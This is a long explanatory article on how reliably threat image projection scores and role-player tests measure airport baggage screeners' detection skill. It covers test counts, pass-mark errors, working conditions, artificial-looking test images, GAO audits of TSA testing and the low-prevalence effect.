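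To check the Spearman–Brown formula, the researchers took screeners with at least 100 tests in a half-year and estimated the correlation between halves of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 tests. They then used the correlation for halves of 25 tests to predict the others. The predictions matched the estimates closely in all eight half-years, so the formula works for this kind of record, at least up to 100 tests.

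The table shows how many tests a screener needed for each level of reliability, and the percentage of screeners who had fewer.

| Half-year | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2015 | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Jan–June 2016 | 98 (16%) | 167 (23%) | 376 (57%) |
| July–Dec 2016 | 113 (16%) | 193 (23%) | 433 (54%) |
| Jan–June 2017 | 123 (18%) | 211 (27%) | 475 (66%) |
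| July–Dec 2017 | 112 (16%) | 191 (21%) | 429 (50%) |
| Jan–June 2018 | 131 (19%) | 224 (29%) | 503 (73%) |
| July–Dec 2018 | 142 (26%) | 243 (46%) | 547 (92%) |
| Jan–June 2019 | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |

The formula links the columns. Solved for k, it becomes

k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / [r₁ × (1 − r₂)]

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a k of (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or 1.71. Multiplying the 93 tests of the first half-year by 1.71 gives 159 tests. Getting from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.86 times as many tests, so each equal gain in reliability requires more additional tests than the last. The figures for 0.9 are the least certain because they come from applying the formula well beyond the 100 tests for which the researchers checked it.

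By the same arithmetic, a rule of thumb is that the reliability of n tests was about n / (n + 40) in the first half-year and n / (n + 81) in the last. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) reports that airports usually analyse the results of anyone who has had at least 20 test images in six months. By this rule, 20 tests had a reliability of about 0.33 in 2015 and 0.20 in 2019. A score based on so few tests is mostly noise and should not have consequences for anybody.

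For most of the period, the average screener was well above that level. With the overall average of 345 tests in a half-year, the rule gives a reliability of about 0.90 for 2015 and 0.81 for 2019. But even in the best half-year, 21% of screeners had too few tests for a reliability of 0.8, and the airport might have wanted to retrain these people.

By 2019, the requirement had doubled, but the number of tests per person had fallen. The exclusion figures in the paper imply an average of roughly 340 tests per screener in the first half-year and just under 200 in the last. The airport attributed this drop to more of its staff working part time in other areas or on new screening systems that the study did not include.

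### Why reliability fell as scores rose

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in a single score, fell over the four years. But the real differences between screeners shrank even faster, and reliability fell because it depends on how large those differences are relative to the error. Meanwhile, the average hit rate rose, passing 90% after the fifth half-year. Buser and colleagues think a ceiling effect is the likely cause.

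In an invented example, the true hit rates at an airport average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 tests per screener, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the reliability is 0.61. If an easier image library halves every screener's miss rate, the average rises to 90% and the standard deviation of the true hit rates falls to 2.5 points. The standard deviation of the error falls only to 3 points, so the reliability drops to 0.41. The screeners' true ranking is the same as before, but 100 tests each now measure it less accurately.

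At the real airport, hit rates may have risen because screeners became better through experience, training or selection. Screeners may also have become familiar with test images that stayed in the library for a long time. The data cannot separate these causes. Only the first would help screeners find a real bomb, but both have the same effect on reliability.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to watch the average hit rate and, when it approaches 90%, to replace the items that nearly everyone catches. Airports should also remove images that are too easy because they look artificial. Hofer and Schwaninger had suggested dropping both the easiest and the hardest items, since images that everyone catches or everyone misses don't help distinguish between screeners. Making the library harder also makes an unchanged pass mark, such as 80%, a higher standard.

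The other way to raise reliability is to collect more tests. A screener with 196 tests, about the average for early 2019, needs 324 for a reliability of 0.8. The airport could raise the test rate from 2.9% of bags to about 4.8%, which is above the usual range of 1% to 4% and would mean more second looks at bags while passengers wait. It could also extend the review period from six months to ten, but the score would then include older results, so a recent decline in the screener's work would take longer to show.

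### What a pass mark does with chance

Reliability describes how well a test separates the members of a group, but it does not directly show how far off one screener's score might be. If a screener catches 16 of 20 test images, the observed hit rate is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If the screener catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

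Suppose an airport sets a pass mark of 80% and retrains anyone who scores below it. A screener with a true hit rate of 85% should pass, and one with a true hit rate of 75% should fail. If every test is an independent draw, the binomial distribution gives each screener's chance of getting the wrong result.

| Number of tests | Screener at 85% fails | Screener at 75% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 41% |
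| 100 | 6–7% | 15% |
| 345 | under 1% | 2% |

With 20 tests, the weaker screener has a good chance of passing. The error rates with 100 tests may look tolerable for a single review, but an error becomes more likely as airports repeat the reviews. A screener with a true detection rate of 85% who takes 100 tests every half-year has a more than 40% chance of failing at least once in four years.

The results also depend on how many screeners are weak. Suppose that in a workforce of 500, 450 screeners detect 85% of threats and 50 detect 75%. After 20 tests each, about 77 of the good screeners and 29 of the weak ones would fall below the mark, so nearly three quarters of those sent for retraining would not need it. After 100 tests each, about 30 good screeners and 43 weak ones would fall below it. It would take several hundred tests per person before almost everyone sent for retraining needed it.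 Many mistakes may be acceptable if the consequence is an hour of extra practice, but they are much harder to defend if people lose pay or their job.

Many screeners will have a true detection rate within a point or two of any pass mark, and no realistic number of tests can reliably show which side of it they are on. With a mark of 80%, a screener whose true rate is exactly 80% has about an even chance of passing, however many tests the airport runs.

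### One test, or three

Everything in the table gets worse with fewer tests, and role-player tests are very scarce. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners passed 79% of the role-player tests at the X-ray station, so an average screener would fail about one test in five. If the tests are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing three in a row is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 49%. An average screener would therefore have a 51% chance of failing at least one of the three.

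With two or three of these tests per person in four years, a supervisor who treated one failure as proof of incompetence would eventually judge about half of the ordinary staff incompetent. A clean record does not prove much either. A strong screener with a 90% chance of passing each test would fail at least one of three about 27% of the time, and a weak one with a 65% chance would pass all three just as often.

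A failed role-player test may still reveal that a particular kind of device is hard to see on a particular machine, or that checkpoint staff do not pass on their suspicions to the person who searches the bag. These findings concern the checkpoint, and an airport can investigate them by combining results from many screeners.

### When screeners work under different conditions

The pass mark was calculated as if both screeners' tests came from the same pool. In practice the pools differ, and it matters whether they differ by chance.

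Some test images are much harder than others. In a sample of 600 test images from one airport, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2025) found that screeners had missed the average threat item in 9% of its showings, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between items. A threat is harder to find when it is turned to an awkward angle, when other objects cover it, or when the bag is cluttered and full of dense material.

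If the software picks items and bags at random, the binomial calculation already allows for the chance that a screener gets a run of hard images. Giving everyone the same items would reduce the error only slightly. Based on figures from Riz à Porta and colleagues, differences between items account for roughly a seventh of the chance variation in a single result, and perhaps less, because their sample deliberately included extra misses. Differences between the bags would account for some more.

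Lasting differences in working conditions, however, do not even out. At the airport in the 2025 reliability study, for example, the two types of X-ray machine had separate libraries. If one screener worked mostly on the first type and a colleague on the second, they would be taking different tests for as long as the arrangement lasted. A split-half analysis would not reveal any advantage this gave one of them, because both halves of that screener's record would contain it and the analysis would count it as part of the true score.

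#### Time and workload

Researchers have used TIP records to study how detection varies with a screener's time at the screen and the number of bags coming through. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport, divided at the median workload of 5.4 images a minute. According to the summary in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the hit rate stayed stable below that workload, but above it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. In what appears to be the same study, the decline began after ten minutes and then accelerated, according to *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Zurich research centre CASRA.

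A fall of seven points would push many people below a pass mark. However, European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, and most of the fall came after that. It is also unclear what changed in the screeners. Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that Meuter and Lacherez could not measure false alarms, so tired screeners may have become worse at recognising threats or merely more reluctant to stop bags.

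The 2023 trial, at another airport, tested longer sessions directly. Researchers randomly assigned screeners to two groups, both working in a quiet room away from passengers. For 18 weeks, 22 screeners could screen for up to an hour at a time, while 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The average hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the workload was high, as it was for about 15% of the images.

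In a statistical model of that trial's results, time, workload, time of day and the date together explained 1.8% of the variance in whether a screener caught a test image. The screener's identity explained 9.9%, and differences between one person's sessions explained 3.4%. Nearly 85% remained unexplained, which includes the difficulty of the particular image and chance. With so much unexplained variance, one test, or even ten, reveals little about the person who took it. The trial had only 22 screeners, so the exact shares are uncertain.

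Latscha and colleagues found a similar result in two years of data from a European airport, covering 1,482 screeners and 642,035 test images. All of the screeners alternated between the noisy checkpoint and a remote room. They missed 13.1% of test images on average at the checkpoint, and working in the remote room raised their hit rate by 1.1 percentage points. The hit rate fell with time and workload in both places, but only slightly within normal sessions.

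The season, which the researchers included because passengers pack differently over the year, had a larger effect than the room. Their estimates imply that a typical screener's hit rate was about two percentage points lower in July and August than in November and December. Screeners differed from one another even more. A screener one standard deviation below average would catch about 80% of the test images at the checkpoint, and one a standard deviation above average would catch about 92%.

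As far as these studies could measure, most of the differences between screeners with long records do not come from their shifts or workplaces. But even a difference of two percentage points matters close to a pass mark. Suppose two equally able people each take 345 tests with a pass mark of 80%, and their working conditions give one a true detection rate of 83% and the other 81%. The first would fail about 6% of the time and the second about 29%. More tests would not remove this unfairness, because the results would still reflect each person's conditions as well as their skill.

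### Adjustment and pooling

An airport could correct for such differences statistically. The simplest way is to compare each result with other screeners' results on the same item, so that a miss on an item that 40% of screeners miss counts for less than a miss on one that 2% miss. The airport that supplied the images for Riz à Porta and colleagues had enough records to do this, with an average of 376 responses per item. Correcting for the bag as well is harder, because each projection into a passenger's bag happens only once, and a person or program would have to rate how cluttered the bag was.

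A more general method is the mixed model, which both field studies of workload used. It uses everyone's data to estimate the effects of conditions such as workload and season and, at the same time, how far each screener differs from the average after allowing for those effects. Latscha and colleagues used theirs to study working conditions, but an airport could use the same kind of model to compare screeners as if they had all worked under the same conditions.

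Pooling deals with small samples. The model moves each screener's estimate towards the group average, and the fewer tests the person has taken, the further it moves. In classical test theory, the corresponding formula is

estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

Suppose the group average is 87% and a new screener has caught 14 of 20 test images, or 70%. With a reliability of 0.33, the estimate of the screener's true detection rate is 87 − 0.33 × 17, or about 81%. If the screener had scored 70% on 345 tests, with a reliability of 0.9, the estimate would be about 72%. A score of 70% would therefore be weak evidence of a problem after 20 tests but a serious concern after 345.

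On average, pooled estimates are closer to the truth than raw hit rates, and they keep the screeners with the fewest tests from filling both ends of a ranking by chance. The drawback is that a newcomer whose true miss rate is 30% looks nearly acceptable until more results arrive. Some screeners may also object to a score that depends partly on their colleagues' results. A sensible response to a low score on few tests would be to schedule more tests for that person and delay any decision until the estimate is reliable.

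Adjusting scores for workload can also introduce errors. Both field studies measured workload as the number of bags a screener handled per minute, which depends on both the queue and how long the screener looks at each bag. Adjusting for this measure would therefore partly offset any drop in a screener's score caused by rushing.

The logs also contain mistakes. Latscha and colleagues found days with an apparent rate of up to 86 bags a minute, and sessions that probably looked too long because somebody had forgotten to log out. They excluded 3.8% of the test results for these and other reasons. A few remaining errors hardly affect a study of 642,035 images, but a colleague's results recorded under the wrong login could determine whether a person with 100 tests scores above or below the mark.

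## Do scores on test images predict the detection of real threats?

With several hundred tests, an airport can measure a screener's hit rate reliably. But a reliable score may still lack validity, the degree to which it reflects what it is meant to measure, here the detection of real threats. Some screeners might, for example, be good at spotting images that software has altered. They would score well month after month, but their scores would be a poor guide to how well they would detect a real gun.

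Real bombs are too rare to check TIP scores against, so the best available substitute is the role-player test.

### Test images compared with role-player tests

Buser and colleagues made this comparison using the four years of records from their European airport. They used 1,184 role-player tests of 468 screeners and left out tests in which the tester carried the item on their body, since the X-ray screener could not have seen it. For each remaining test, they calculated the screener's hit rate on all test images from the six months before and the six months after. Most of the role-player tests involved bombs, but the exact mix is uncertain because the paper's counts by category add up to 1,483 rather than 1,184.

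Screeners with higher TIP hit rates passed more of the role-player tests. The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a screener with the average chance of 79% has odds of 0.79 / 0.21, or about 3.8 to 1. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of passing. (The paper's text gives this odds ratio as 1.481, but the table gives 1.463, which agrees with the coefficient beside it.) The standard error in the table implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.25 to 1.72, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation for the link.

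If an average screener passes 79% of role-player tests, a screener whose TIP hit rate is one standard deviation above average would pass about 85%, and one whose hit rate is one standard deviation below average would pass about 72%. At the airport that Latscha and colleagues studied, one standard deviation was about six percentage points of TIP hit rate. If the spread was similar here, these two screeners would differ by 12 points on test images and 13 points on role-player tests.

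That difference is useful across a workforce, but it would be hard to see between two screeners. If each took one role-player test, the better screener would pass and the weaker one fail about 24% of the time. The reverse would happen about 11% of the time, and they would get the same result the other 65% of the time.

The statistical model controlled for the type of item, the checkpoint, the type of X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test, which the airport's quality control team rated on three levels. Without these controls, a screener who happened to get easy tests would look more able than a colleague who got hard ones. The model also accounted for most screeners appearing in the data more than once.

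Difficulty mattered far more than the screener's TIP score. The table shows the chances of detecting a gun at the baseline checkpoint and machine type, calculated from the model's coefficients.

| Difficulty of the role-player test | TIP score one SD below average | Average TIP score | TIP score one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| **Level 2** | 51% | 61% | 69% |
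| **Level 3** | 27% | 35% | 44% |

On the hardest tests, even a screener with a very good TIP record would miss the gun more often than not. Moving from the hardest level to the easiest changes the odds of detection as much as raising the TIP hit rate by more than five standard deviations. The difficulty ratings may exaggerate this effect somewhat, because the quality control team reviewed them after each test, and people who know that a screener missed an item may be inclined to call it hard.

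The other controls had sizeable effects too. The odds of finding a knife were about half those of finding a gun, while the odds for bombs and guns did not differ significantly. The odds of detection at the transfer checkpoint were almost four times those at the baseline checkpoint. The paper does not explain this difference, but the staff, the passengers or the way the airport ran its tests there could have contributed.

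### Other explanations for the link

Some of the association could come from the screeners' criterion, meaning how readily they stop bags, because a screener who stops bags more readily will catch more test images and more role-players. In his doctoral thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, Buser points out that whether ability or readiness led to the find doesn't immediately matter for security. The evidence therefore supports using TIP hit rates as a guide to who catches threats, but it doesn't show whether those screeners are better at telling threats from harmless bags.

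The link could also come from changes over time. The average TIP hit rate rose over the four years, and the model does not control for the date. If role-player results improved over the same period, for instance because the whole workforce gained experience, later tests would tend to combine high TIP scores with passes. This would produce a link even if screeners with higher TIP scores were no more likely to pass than their colleagues tested in the same month. Controlling for the half-year in which each test took place would be an easy way to check.

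Half of the time window for the TIP scores came after the role-player test, so the word "predict" also applies only loosely here. Staff discussed each outcome with the screeners involved. If a failure led someone to practise more, their later TIP scores would rise, and the measured link would be weaker than the real one. A stricter design would use only the test images from before each role-player test, though this would leave fewer images per person.

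The recorded outcome may not always reflect the screener's own decision. The airport recorded a hit if staff found the item and a miss if they didn't. A screener who rightly stopped a bag could be given a miss if a colleague searched it badly, and one who saw nothing could be given a hit if the bag went to a random search. Such errors would mostly make the link between the two records look weaker.

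Two further analyses supported the result, with very similar coefficients. One used a different type of statistical model, which had technical problems with these data, and the other included only screeners who had taken four or more role-player tests. On balance, the study is good evidence that TIP scores are informative about how well screeners detect physical objects, although it covers only one airport and one kind of test image, the fictional threat item. Buser and colleagues expect whole-bag images to be more valid, because staff can inspect each one and remove those that look wrong, but they leave that comparison to future research.

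### Mixed results from the United States

In an earlier American study, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) examined whether a short tablet test could identify good screeners. TSA officers looked at 72 simulated X-ray images of bags and tapped on any prohibited item. Those who did well were also more accurate and faster at the checkpoint.

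The researchers judged the tablet test against measures of performance at work, including TIP and role-player results. According to Buser and colleagues, those two measures correlated at .31 in one data set and not at all in another, and Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the validity of TIP for assessing screeners was still unclear. In a 2017 conference poster on the study, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that aims to predict and assess aviation security performance.

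The American and European results are compatible, although they look different. An odds ratio of 1.46 converts roughly to a correlation of .16 between a screener's TIP hit rate and the outcome of one role-player test. Averaging two or three role-player tests per person reduces the effect of luck and raises the correlation to about .24. A correlation of .31 is quite plausible if officers each took a few more tests.

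Correlations this small are also easy to miss. A study would need about 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .16, and about 135 for one of .24. One positive and one null result are therefore roughly what one might expect if TIP has modest validity and role-player records are short. The same results might also occur if validity differs between airports, and two data sets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

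### Why a score of 90% does not mean 90% of threats

At the European airport, the average TIP hit rate exceeded 90% during the study, but screeners passed only 79% of the role-player tests. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to detect 90% of actual threats, which are harder to detect on average. TIP scores can still help to rank screeners or to follow a group over time.

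The 79% isn't such an estimate either, because it depends on the mix of difficulty that the quality control team chose. The model's coefficients imply that a programme with only level 3 tests would have had a pass rate far below 79%, and an airport could raise its pass rate by hiding the test items less well. A terrorist would presumably choose the hiding method that was hardest to detect among those they could manage, and nobody knows how often screeners would catch that.

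### Test images that look artificial

The gap may exist partly because some test images look fake. The ethnographer Chiara Bassetti, who interviewed screeners and observed them at work, reported that they recognise some test images by their artificial look. In their 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues set out to measure how common such images are.

They distinguished between flaws in the image, which they call artifacts, and unrealistic scenarios. In a placement artifact, the threat seems to pass through another object, such as a bomb that sticks out of the solid heel of a shoe. In an alignment artifact, the threat lies at an odd angle to everything around it. For example, a bomb might tilt at 45 degrees above a flat laptop and appear to float. An unrealistic scenario may have no technical flaw, but it shows the threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

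The researchers took 600 test images from 14 X-ray machines at an airport, half from winter and half from summer. They showed the images to 51 cabin screeners, and at least 12 people rated each image from 1 to 7. An image counted as flawed if its average rating was 5 or higher. The results below are corrected for the extra misses that the researchers deliberately included.

| Feature of the image | Share of test images |
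|---|---|
| **Placement artifact** | 17% |
| **Alignment artifact** | 15% |
| **At least one of these artifacts** | 24% |
| **Unrealistic scenario** | 26% |
| **An artifact or an unrealistic scenario** | 34% |
| **Artificial in general** | 14% |

The screeners largely agreed on these features, but not on wrong colours, sizes, edges or resolution. No image reached an average of 5 on any of those four.

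Far fewer images were judged artificial in general (14%) than were judged to contain artifacts. The researchers asked the general question first, and they suggest that the specific questions then narrowed people's attention until they noticed flaws. A screener at a checkpoint has a few seconds for each bag and isn't asked about flaws, so 14% may be closer to the share of images that would look artificial to someone at work. But screeners at work know that tests are coming and may have learned what to look for.

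When the software projected the threat onto a bag, a suitcase or a backpack, 8% of the images had an artifact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 65% when it projected the threat onto a tray with loose items, such as a jacket, a wallet or a pair of shoes. A tray has few places to hide a bomb, so one inserted by the software is likely to lie in plain view or at a strange angle.

### How much artifacts help screeners

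An artificial look affects the score only if it changes how often people catch the threat. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 83 other screeners and the same 600 images, each available with and without the inserted threat. Every screener judged 600 images at a computer, a quarter of which contained a threat, and marked the position of anything suspicious. At least 20 people judged each image, so the researchers could calculate a miss rate for each one.

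They then estimated how artifacts affected the miss rate, along with the angle of the threat, the material covering it and the complexity of the bag (how cluttered and dense it was). They used a path model, a set of linked equations in which one feature can affect the miss rate through another. Complex bags, for example, made threats harder to find mainly because more objects covered the threats.

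Placement artifacts, such as a bomb that passes through a shoe, made no measurable difference. A clear alignment artifact, such as a tilted item, lowered an image's miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. The researchers explain that orientation is one of the basic features people notice before they recognise an object, so a tilted item can draw attention early. A screener can see that a bomb passes through a shoe only after recognising the two as separate objects, and by then has probably found the threat.

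Alignment artifacts occurred in only about one image in six, so they had little effect on the overall score. Without them, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to about 12.8%. The researchers add that a screener who found threats only through misalignment would catch about one in six, whereas the actual hit rate was 88%. Screeners must therefore find most test images by recognising the threat.

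This is convincing for the average score but less so for comparing individuals. If artifacts raise everyone's hit rate by one point, the ranking stays the same, but if only a few screeners have learned to exploit them, those screeners gain an undeserved advantage. The study measured the difficulty of images and did not compare how much individual screeners exploit artifacts. The researchers suggest examining whether experienced screeners are better at spotting them. The path model also rests on correlations between features of existing images. An experiment that rotated the same bomb in the same bag would be a cleaner test.

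Easy bags distorted the score much more than artifacts did. When the researchers excluded test images with bags of low complexity, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Software picks bags without regard to how well they would hide a weapon, but an attacker would probably choose a full one. A difference of this size could explain most of the gap between TIP and role-player results at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. However, the two studies used different data, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

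The remedy would be to project threats more often onto bags of at least medium complexity. Only 6% of those images had artifacts, compared with 24% overall. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against dropping simple bags altogether, however. The system would need to judge each bag's complexity before inserting a threat. One published method estimates clutter by filtering the image for fine detail, and opacity by measuring the share of very dark pixels. An airport would have to calibrate this method for its own machines and check it against screeners' ratings. All these results come from machines with a single flat view, so they may not apply to newer scanners that produce several views or a three-dimensional image.

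### Familiar threats

A realistic test image can still be too easy if the screener has seen the same object before, which may be one reason hit rates rose at the European airport. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, the hit rate under the normal instruction was 21 percentage points higher for familiar items than for new ones. The new items may also have been harder in other ways, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

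Test images are partly meant to familiarise screeners with threats. Screeners who have seen many detonators ought to recognise a real one more readily, and a high score then reflects useful knowledge. But screeners may also remember a particular picture, such as a bomb with an unusual loop of wire, which raises their score without helping them detect a different bomb. Buser's thesis recommends large image libraries and regular replacement of images to prevent this overlearning. Airports could also compare each screener's hit rates on new and old images of similar difficulty. A screener whose hit rate falls sharply whenever new images arrive has probably been relying on memory.

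### How sound are role-player tests?

So far, the role-player test has been the standard of comparison, but it has faults too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the TSA's testing in *Aviation Security* (2016). At the time, the TSA ran roughly 6,500 role-player tests a year through a programme in which officials at each airport organised the tests.

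TSA headquarters became suspicious because some airports reported much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. It hired a contractor to repeat the tests independently at 40 airports. At most of them, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on the local ones. The TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably made screeners look better than they were. The figures are classified.

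The most likely reason was that screeners knew about the tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted struggled to find role-players whom the staff would not recognise. One airport used state and local government employees and border agency officers, some of whom screeners might well know. A smaller airport used new recruits, members of the National Guard and staff from other federal agencies. When the contractor continued testing for another six months, the gap between its results and the local ones narrowed. The TSA attributed this to better communication with the airports.

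The problem remained three years later. By then, airport teams and TSA headquarters teams were both carrying out the same test scenarios. For *Aviation Security* (2019), GAO calculated detection rates from about 12,000 tests in the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 in the first half of 2018. In all three half-years, the airport teams recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters teams, both for items in bags and for items on the body. The differences were shrinking but still exceeded the TSA's limit for acceptable data. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet the standard.

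GAO's auditors found some of the reasons at two airports. At one, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, as was usual there, which could have alerted any screener who knew him. At the other, a screener told them that staff often recognised a test because the organisers always used the same bag. Such clues may also help explain the better results for checked baggage, where screeners often work out of sight of passengers and cannot recognise a tester or an official, though GAO does not offer this explanation.

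The difficulty of the tests also varied. About 80 local teams built their own test items from headquarters' instructions. They received a kit with some of the parts, such as imitation explosive, but had to obtain others and pack the bag themselves. Two screeners given the same scenario might therefore have seen quite different X-ray images.

After a failure, the tester had to choose one of three causes: the screener did not know the procedure, carried it out badly or did not consider it important enough. Several headquarters testers told GAO that they chose one particular cause by default after ruling out the other two. A cause chosen this way is a poor basis for deciding what a screener needs to learn.

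Another TSA office, called Inspection, had stricter methods. Its teams told the airport's security director about the tests only just before they began. They tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because there is no reliable way to stop word from spreading. Headquarters specialists built the test items and hid them the same way each time, and testers had a prepared story about the purpose of their trip. The office also discarded results from officers who had encountered the same test item before. These precautions require time and staff, which helps explain why tests of this quality are scarce.

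If screeners recognise a role-player, nearly everyone passes, and the result depends less on skill at reading X-ray images. This would normally hide part of a real link between TIP scores and detection. It could also create a false link if the same people are good at spotting both testers and artificial images. The American findings do not show that either happened at the European airport, where the pass rate was 79% and failures were still common. But a weak correlation between TIP scores and role-player results may reflect faults in the role-player test as much as faults in TIP.

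### The 2015 tests of body scanners

The best-known role-player tests took place in 2015, when undercover testers from the Inspector General of the US Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, tried to get threats past checkpoints at eight airports. The results are classified, but they leaked, and news outlets reported that screeners had failed about 95% of the tests (96% according to Defense Daily). People often take these results as proof that screeners cannot read X-ray images.

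According to the unclassified summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General, those tests were meant to measure how well body scanners, their software and the checkpoint staff identified and dealt with possible threats. The scanners look for objects under a passenger's clothing. The software then draws a box around anything unusual on a generic outline of a body, and staff check that spot. The testers had hidden the items on their bodies, so the person watching the X-ray images of bags could not have found them.

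The 95% failure rate also cannot be broken down by individual screener. In Senate testimony quoted in emptywheel's *TSA Security Still Not Secure*, the Inspector General, John Roth, said the tests covered the checkpoint system as a whole and not specific parts of it. His team found failures of technology, procedure and human judgement. The head of the TSA, Peter Neffenger, said the scanners worked as designed when staff used them properly, which would put more of the blame on people and procedures. In its 2016 report, GAO left these tests out of its review of screener performance because they tested the limits of the whole system, including its equipment. The rate is alarming evidence about how those checkpoints handled items under clothing in 2015, but it is compatible with almost any level of skill at the X-ray screen.

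## Does inserting test images change how well screeners search?

Airports insert test images to improve screeners' work as well as to measure it. According to the TSA's web page *Threat Image Projection*, the images keep officers "focused and attentive". In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, Fobes and McAnulty (1995) expected that screeners would become familiar with more kinds of threat, and that frequent tests with feedback would keep them motivated and alert. If so, a TIP score measures how well someone searches while the tests are running, and the same person might do worse at a checkpoint without them.

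### Why screeners miss rare threats

Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect is the main reason to expect that inserting test images helps screeners search. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage task. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

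In 2007 Wolfe and a larger team tried seven ways of reducing these misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they had people search in pairs, forced them to respond more slowly, and mixed common targets in with the rare ones, among other methods. The only method that raised the detection of rare targets was a short burst of images in which targets were common and people received feedback.

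In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for rare guns and knives over a long session without feedback, except during a burst in the middle. Half the burst's images contained a weapon. After each answer in the burst, the image stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red, along with praise for finding it or a notice that it had been missed. Detection of rare weapons then improved, even though the burst used different guns and knives from the main task, but false alarms also rose.

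In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported that newly trained airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare, and raised the alarm more readily after a short period in which threats were common and they received feedback. Experience probably does little to reduce the effect of rarity, since the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found that it affected professionals (radiologists and security officers) about as much as it affected novices.

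### Criterion or sensitivity?

When targets are rare, people mainly change their criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 1–30% of images with one where they appeared in about half. People's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ differed by only 0.13, which was not significant. Small studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

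The result for sensitivity is less certain. A stricter criterion can raise d′ by itself, so sensitivity could have fallen even if d′ did not change.

Some independent evidence from baggage search counts against such a loss. Sterchi and colleagues note that in the 2007 experiments, hit and false alarm rates at different prevalence levels lay roughly on a line with a slope of 0.6 on the z scale, close to the slopes in their own experiments, which did not vary how rare the threats were. If rarity had also reduced sensitivity, hit rates would have fallen further and the line from the 2007 experiments would have been steeper. However, Becker and colleagues cite the 2013 study of new screeners as an exception that did report a change in sensitivity.

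A stricter criterion in these calculations can also reflect a shorter search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A screener who skips part of an image will have fewer hits, because they miss any threat there, and fewer false alarms, because they don't see harmless objects that might have worried them. Telling this screener to be more suspicious would do little good unless they also searched for longer.

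### What watchkeeping experiments suggest

In the 1960s, long before airports used TIP, Colquhoun and Baddeley published experiments in which people watched or listened for an occasional signal that differed from the rest. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, only people's criterion changed when signals were more likely. They responded more readily but were no better at telling signals from non-signals. Adding artificial signals makes signals more frequent, so this evidence suggests that a radar operator who received them would detect more real signals mainly by responding more often, which would also cause more false alarms.

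Baggage screening differs from the watchkeeping experiments in ways that could matter. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief, while a medical or baggage image stays in view until the person decides. Most of the research also used watches of an hour or more, and Fobes and McAnulty doubted that its results applied directly to screeners who change position after 20 or 30 minutes. They were more concerned about the effect of going months or years without a real bomb.

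Cormier and Fobes expected inserted images to counteract the drift towards a stricter criterion if screeners received immediate feedback. They also wanted sensitivity to rise, because otherwise the extra hits would come with more bag searches. They thought this was possible because screeners who never see a threat gradually forget the steps for examining a suspicious image, and test images let them practise.

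### How much do airport tests change prevalence?

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software tested screeners on 2.9% of bags. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of images, so a checkpoint with TIP resembles the laboratory condition in which people miss many targets. Targets were far more common in the bursts, where half the images contained a weapon.

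Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, raising prevalence from almost zero to 2.9% would relax the criterion by only 0.16 standard deviations. That figure is very uncertain because few of the studies used a prevalence below 1%. Going from never seeing a bomb to seeing one every day could matter much more than an equal increase from a higher starting prevalence.

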